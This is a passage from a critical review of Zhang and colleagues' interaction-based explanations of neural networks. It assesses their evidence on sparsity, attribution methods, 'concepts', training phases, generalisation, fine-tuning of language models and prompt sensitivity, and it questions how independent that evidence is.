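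This is valuable support for sparsity from researchers in California, who tested much longer inputs than Zhang did. But their interactions are Fourier terms, which depend on whether the number of masked variables in a set is odd or even. A single AND interaction among five words takes 32 Fourier terms, while the odd-or-even output, which AND interactions cannot describe sparsely, takes only one. An earlier algorithm based on Harsanyi's formula had failed in practice because the formula amplifies noise, so Kang and colleagues chose Fourier terms. A network's output may therefore be simple even if AND and OR are not the natural terms for describing it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are "not the only possible representation".

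### Searching for the sparsest result

Zhang's group chooses the numbers γ by minimizing the combined size of all the interactions. A critic could object that a procedure designed to find sparse explanations will naturally find them.

However, the search can't create sparsity in arbitrary outputs. Matching 1,024 unrelated numbers exactly generally takes about 1,024 effects, no matter how we divide the output between AND and OR. Ren and colleagues also defined their interactions with AND alone, so they had no division to adjust. The small number of interactions therefore does seem to be a real property of the networks on these inputs.

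It is much less certain which interactions they are. Chen and colleagues ran the search twice on the same language model and sentences, with different starting values of γ, and kept the hundred largest interactions each time. Only 21 per cent were the same. A doctor who wanted to know why a network recommended surgery could get two short, accurate and largely different explanations.

Noise adds to the problem because small random errors in the outputs combine when an interaction is computed. The variance of the resulting error doubles with every additional variable, so for a ten-variable interaction it is 1,024 times the variance of the error in a single output. The group therefore lets the search discard a small part of each output as noise. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) still includes this step and warns that small noise can significantly affect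 high-order interactions.

To get more stable results, Chen and colleagues analyse several networks at once. For each set of variables, their procedure mainly penalises the largest effect found in any of the networks, so the others can have the same interaction with little added penalty. The networks then share more interactions than they do under separate searches. But part of this improvement comes from the procedure itself, which favours shared interactions, so agreement between networks is weaker evidence than it would be if each had been analysed separately.

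### Where does the computation happen?

Zhang calculates interactions from a network's outputs alone, so even a stable list of them wouldn't show which layer combines "cats" with "dogs", or how. This is the main difference from mechanistic interpretability, and Zhang and colleagues present it as an advantage. They argue that the whole network encodes an interaction, and that interactions carry over from one network to another, whereas individual neurons do not. That would make interactions useful for comparing networks, but they don't help an engineer find and repair a faulty component.

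Butler and colleagues see the two kinds of research as complementary, and would ask which inputs matter before asking how the model computes with them. The same mathematics can also apply to a network's internal parts. They treated attention heads, which pass information between words in a language model, as the variables and removed different combinations of them from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Using the interactions they found, they could remove more heads than with a method that scored each head separately.

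Zhang's group has also taken a step in this direction. *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs* redefines interactions so that the variables are the main components of an intermediate layer's features, rather than words or image regions. Researchers can then study what a chosen layer contributes, but they still have to work out how the network computes those features.

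## What does the theory explain, and how good is the evidence?

Zhang wants to use interactions to explain many facts about networks at once. By Ren and colleagues' own count, his group had written more than thirty papers on interactions by 2024. The papers with the largest claims are about attribution methods, the concepts in networks, how training proceeds, and performance on new data. In two papers from 2026, the group also uses interactions to study how further training changes large language models and how much different models agree.

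### Why attribution methods disagree

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* that attribution methods disagree because they divide the same effects differently. The paper is an early version of their 2024 journal article.

They begin with a Taylor expansion, which describes a smooth function by its behaviour around one point. Here the point is the baseline input, and the expansion is a long sum of products, each containing one or more input variables. The products that contain only one variable make up its independent effect. Those that contain several variables make up their joint effect, and Deng and colleagues prove that this equals the AND interaction from Harsanyi's formula. Each method's score for variable i then has the form

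a_i = Σ_j w_ij · ψ(j) + Σ_S w_iS · J(S)

where ψ(j) is the independent effect of variable j and J(S) is the joint effect of the set S. The methods differ in the weights w.

In the earlier example with words a, b and c, the independent effects were 1, 2 and 0, the joint effect of a and b was 4, and the joint effect of all three words was 3. Occlusion-1, which masks one word at a time, credits each word with the full value of every joint effect that involves it. Word a gets 1 + 4 + 3 = 8, b gets 9 and c gets 3, for a total of 20, twice the network's output. The Shapley values, which split each joint effect equally among its words, were 4, 5 and 1, which add up to 10. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, divides each joint effect in proportion to the variables' exponents. For an effect of the form x₁²x₂x₃², it gives two fifths to x₁, one fifth to x₂ and two fifths to x₃.

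Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a fair division:

- The scores should cover almost the whole expansion.
- A variable should get no share of an effect that doesn't involve it.
- The shares of each effect should add up to that effect.

| Methods | Problem |
|---|---|
| Gradient×Input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM | They cover too little of the expansion |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | They credit variables that are not involved |
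| Occlusion-1, Prediction Difference | The shares add up to more than the effect |
| Occlusion-patch | It credits uninvolved variables, and the shares add up to too much |
| Shapley value, Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel | None |

The basic idea is older than Zhang's involvement. Deng, Zou and four other researchers published a Taylor framework for seven methods in 2021, without Zhang.

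The rewriting shows where the methods differ, but not which one to use. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy all three principles but give different scores. Deng and colleagues accept that a method can satisfy the principles without being ideal. When they tested methods on photographs, those that satisfied all three were only slightly better on average than the others at locating the labelled object.

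The numerical check is also narrow. Deng and colleagues compared their formulas with the real scores of seven methods, using simple polynomials and small three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. The average error never exceeded 2.7 per cent. But they placed the baseline close to the input, where a short Taylor expansion is usually accurate. They left out the methods that pass scores back through a network layer by layer, because their formulas for those mainly describe a single step between layers. Many real networks are not smooth, so the expansion applies only to smoothed versions of them.

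### Do networks learn interactions as concepts?

Zhang's group often calls interactions "concepts", which is a much stronger claim than saying that they add up to the network's output. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) raise the possibility that interactions are "just a mathematical game". They reason that real concepts should be few, recur in different inputs, appear in different networks trained for the same task, and consistently favour or oppose a category.

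Li and Zhang trained networks on noughts-and-crosses positions, wifi signal strengths, pictures of digits, faces and birds, and three-dimensional models of objects. A typical input had about 20 to 80 strong interactions, meaning those at least 5 per cent as strong as the strongest one. They listed the most frequent interactions in each category, and lists of 30 to 100 usually covered more than 60 to 80 per cent of the strong interactions in an input. One interaction, between the light, front wheel and middle frame, raised the score for "motorbike" in each of five motorbikes.

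This test needs variables that mean the same thing in every input. The motorbike data came with labelled parts, and a square on a noughts-and-crosses board is always the same square, but the third word of a sentence has no fixed meaning. All the noughts-and-crosses positions also had the same completed row, so it is less surprising that they shared interactions.

Li and Zhang compared the interactions in pairs of networks. About 50 per cent of one network's interactions also appeared in the other, and this share rose to about 95 per cent as they restricted the comparison to stronger interactions. Random sets of the same size usually overlapped by less than 5 per cent. The interactions also pushed in a consistent direction in over 80 per cent of cases on average, where 50 per cent would mean an even split.

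The failures are perhaps the paper's best evidence. When Li and Zhang gave some training examples wrong labels or added noise to the inputs, the interactions became less consistent and recurred less often. Universal matching holds for these networks too, so the tests detect something that the algebra doesn't guarantee. In another experiment, every bird was blue and every background red, so the networks could rely on colour alone, and interactions between image regions became much weaker.

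Still, networks with similar outputs have similar interactions however they compute their answers, so calling these interactions "concepts" overstates what the comparison between networks shows. Li and Zhang themselves conclude that it is too early to call interactions an essential explanation of a network.

### Simple interactions before complex ones

Overfitting means that a network learns peculiarities of its training data that don't help with new data. As this happens, the gap between its error on training examples and its error on test examples grows. Zhang's group says that interactions explain when this gap starts to grow.

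In the 2024 conference paper *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren and colleagues followed image, text and 3D-shape networks through training. Before training, most of the interaction strength is in the medium orders, as we would expect from noise, because ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. In the first phase of training, medium-order and high-order interactions fade, and the network keeps mainly low-order ones. In the second phase, it learns interactions of steadily higher order, and the gap between training and test error starts to grow at about the same time.

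The group had already observed the two phases, and in the new paper Ren and colleagues offer a proof. They treat learning as a regression onto the interactions the network will have at the end of training, with random noise disturbing each interaction. They assume that these disturbances are independent, that their variance doubles with every additional variable, and that the noise level σ² falls during training.

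A simplified case shows why complex interactions come later. If we ignore the overlap between interactions, the regression keeps this fraction of an interaction of order k:

1 / (1 + 4^k · σ²)

One factor of 2^k comes from the noise, and the other arises because all k variables are visible in only one of every 2^k masked samples. With σ² = 0.01, the network keeps 96 per cent of a single-variable effect, 61 per cent of a three-variable interaction and 9 per cent of a five-variable one. When σ² falls to 0.0001, the five-variable figure rises to 91 per cent. The full solution, which has to handle all the overlaps at once, also favours low-order interactions, but less so as the noise decreases.

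So the proof derives the second phase from an assumption about how noise falls, but doesn't derive that assumption from the training algorithm. The account of the first phase is looser still, as Ren and colleagues only describe it as the network's passage from its random starting point to the solution for high noise.

The predicted curves match the measured ones well, but Ren and colleagues drew them using the interactions from the finished network and chose the value of σ² that gave the best match at each stage of training. The fit is still constrained, because one adjustable number has to reproduce the strengths of interactions of all orders. But nobody could use the method to predict overfitting before training a network, and some other process that holds back complex interactions might fit just as well.

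### Which interactions carry over to new data?

If complex interactions cause overfitting, they should be less common in new data than simple ones. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN*, a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, tests this by comparing the average strength of each interaction in training and test examples. It adds up the smaller of the two values for every interaction and divides the total by the sum of the larger values. If two interactions have strengths of 3 and 1 in training and 2 and 2 in testing, the similarity is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The similarity falls as interactions get more complex, and *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples* (2025) reports the same pattern. But part of the decline could be a measurement problem, because random errors in the network's outputs distort complex interactions the most.

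Cheng and colleagues then tried to separate the two kinds of interaction. They propose that the strength of generalisable interactions declines with order, while that of non-generalisable ones peaks at medium orders, as in an untrained network. To test this, they added random noise to the parameters of trained networks, or made small, deliberately misleading changes to the inputs. The new interactions peaked in strength at medium orders, as predicted. When they fitted both curves to the disturbed networks, the medium-order curve grew with the amount of noise, while the declining one hardly changed.

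But the experiment assumes that added noise has similar effects to overfitting, which is part of what it should establish. The fit also has four adjustable numbers. And because it only describes totals for each order, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether any particular interaction will generalise. It therefore couldn't help a doctor decide whether to trust one pattern in a network's diagnosis.

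Three months later the group proposed a test of whether a single interaction generalises. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, trained a second network on the test data and counted an interaction as generalisable if it had a noticeable effect in the same direction in both networks. With this test they found three phases of training, whereas the group had earlier found two. In the new middle phase, the network learns more complex interactions while its test error keeps falling, but more slowly. The gap between training and test error keeps widening only in the last phase, when the test error may also start to rise. A rise in complexity alone is therefore a poor sign that training has gone on too long.

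Zhang and colleagues go too far when they call the learning of non-generalisable interactions the direct cause of the gap between training and test error. The output is always the sum of the interactions, so we can write any change in performance as a change in interactions, whatever caused it. To show a cause, researchers would have to suppress the non-generalisable interactions during training and find that the gap shrinks.

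### Language models

Engineers often adapt a general language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of good answers. Some researchers find that this helps, while others find that it makes the model worse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* attributes both results to the amount of training. Its experiments used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on emotion labels, legal questions or general instructions.

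Most of the useful change came within about the first 1,000 steps. The models lost many complex interactions whose positive and negative effects almost cancelled out, and kept a small number of simpler ones. In most cases, interactions shared with a different language model made up more than half of the total strength of those that remained. After that, the models mainly gained new complex interactions that cancelled out and were rarely found in other models.

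Zhang and his co-authors suggest using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. But they report that the later interactions appear as the gap between training and test error grows, and engineers can measure this gap with much less computation. Interactions would be worth the extra computation if engineers could use them to detect overfitting earlier or to identify the examples causing it.

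"Generalisable" also has a new meaning here. In the 2025 work, an interaction was generalisable if it carried over to test data. Here it only has to appear in another language model, and two models trained on similar web pages can share a mistake.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* examines how far models share interactions, comparing fifteen open models on financial texts and Wikipedia articles. For each prediction, a model on average shared 2 to 22 interactions with another model and did not share 58 to 78. The shared interactions were simpler and stronger. Among the more advanced models, they accounted for 61 to 77 per cent of the score, which the group takes as a sign that good models converge on the same patterns.

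That percentage compares net effects. If the shared interactions add 6 to the score, while the others add 10 and subtract 8, the shared part is 6 / (6 + 2), or 75 per cent, though it has only a quarter of the total strength. The group also chose target words that both models ranked highly, which favours agreement. Chen and colleagues showed that two searches on a single model can find largely different interactions, so some of those that seem unique to one model may just be products of the search.

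The same problem affects the largest application so far. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how 50 open models react to trivial changes in a prompt. In one example, a model had to say which of four animals does not lay eggs. It correctly chose dogs, but switched to chickens when the heading "Answers" became "ANSWERS". The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

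When a small edit changed the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed their sign, and under 7 per cent kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions changed substantially. Larger models, fine-tuned models and models given a few worked examples first were less sensitive. Models that use all their parameters for every word were generally less sensitive than those that use only some. All four factors mainly stabilised simple interactions, which were already the most stable.

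Qin and colleagues see this as hidden instability in the models, but it could equally be instability in the explanations. If changing the capitalization doesn't change the answer but does change most of the patterns that supposedly produced it, we have reason to doubt that the model was using those patterns. Extracting the interactions twice from the same prompt would show how much of the variation comes from the method.

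### How independent is the evidence?

Zhang co-wrote the concept tests, the two-phase proof, the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the three-phase report, and the studies of fine-tuning and of agreement between models. Qin and colleagues work at Tongji University, but their corresponding author, Wen Shen, is listed as a co-author of the 2023 sparsity proof from Zhang's group. They also use the theory as a tool and don't set out to challenge it.

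There is also a commercial interest. The fine-tuning paper cites SymTrustAI, a diagnostic platform for AI systems, as an example of industrial use, and the study of agreement between models lists SymTrustAI as an affiliation for one author.

The sparsity claim has the strongest outside support, from work in California by Kang, Butler and their colleagues. That support doesn't extend to the claims that training has two phases or that simple interactions are more reliable.

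Outside critics have also attacked the wider practice of explaining a network after training. Ren and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who warned that inaccurate explanations could do harm in high-stakes decisions, and Ghassemi and others, who called relying on current methods in medicine a false hope. Ren and colleagues accept that a simple model can match a network's outputs without working in the same way. They reply that interactions are sparse, match the network on every masked input, recur across examples and favour particular categories. But all four properties concern outputs, so they don't show that the network works the way the simple model does.

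The papers also depend heavily on one another. The group reported in earlier work that complex (high-order) interactions generalise poorly, and the fine-tuning study uses high order as one sign that an interaction is noise. If measurement error explains part of the earlier result, the later study has the same flaw.
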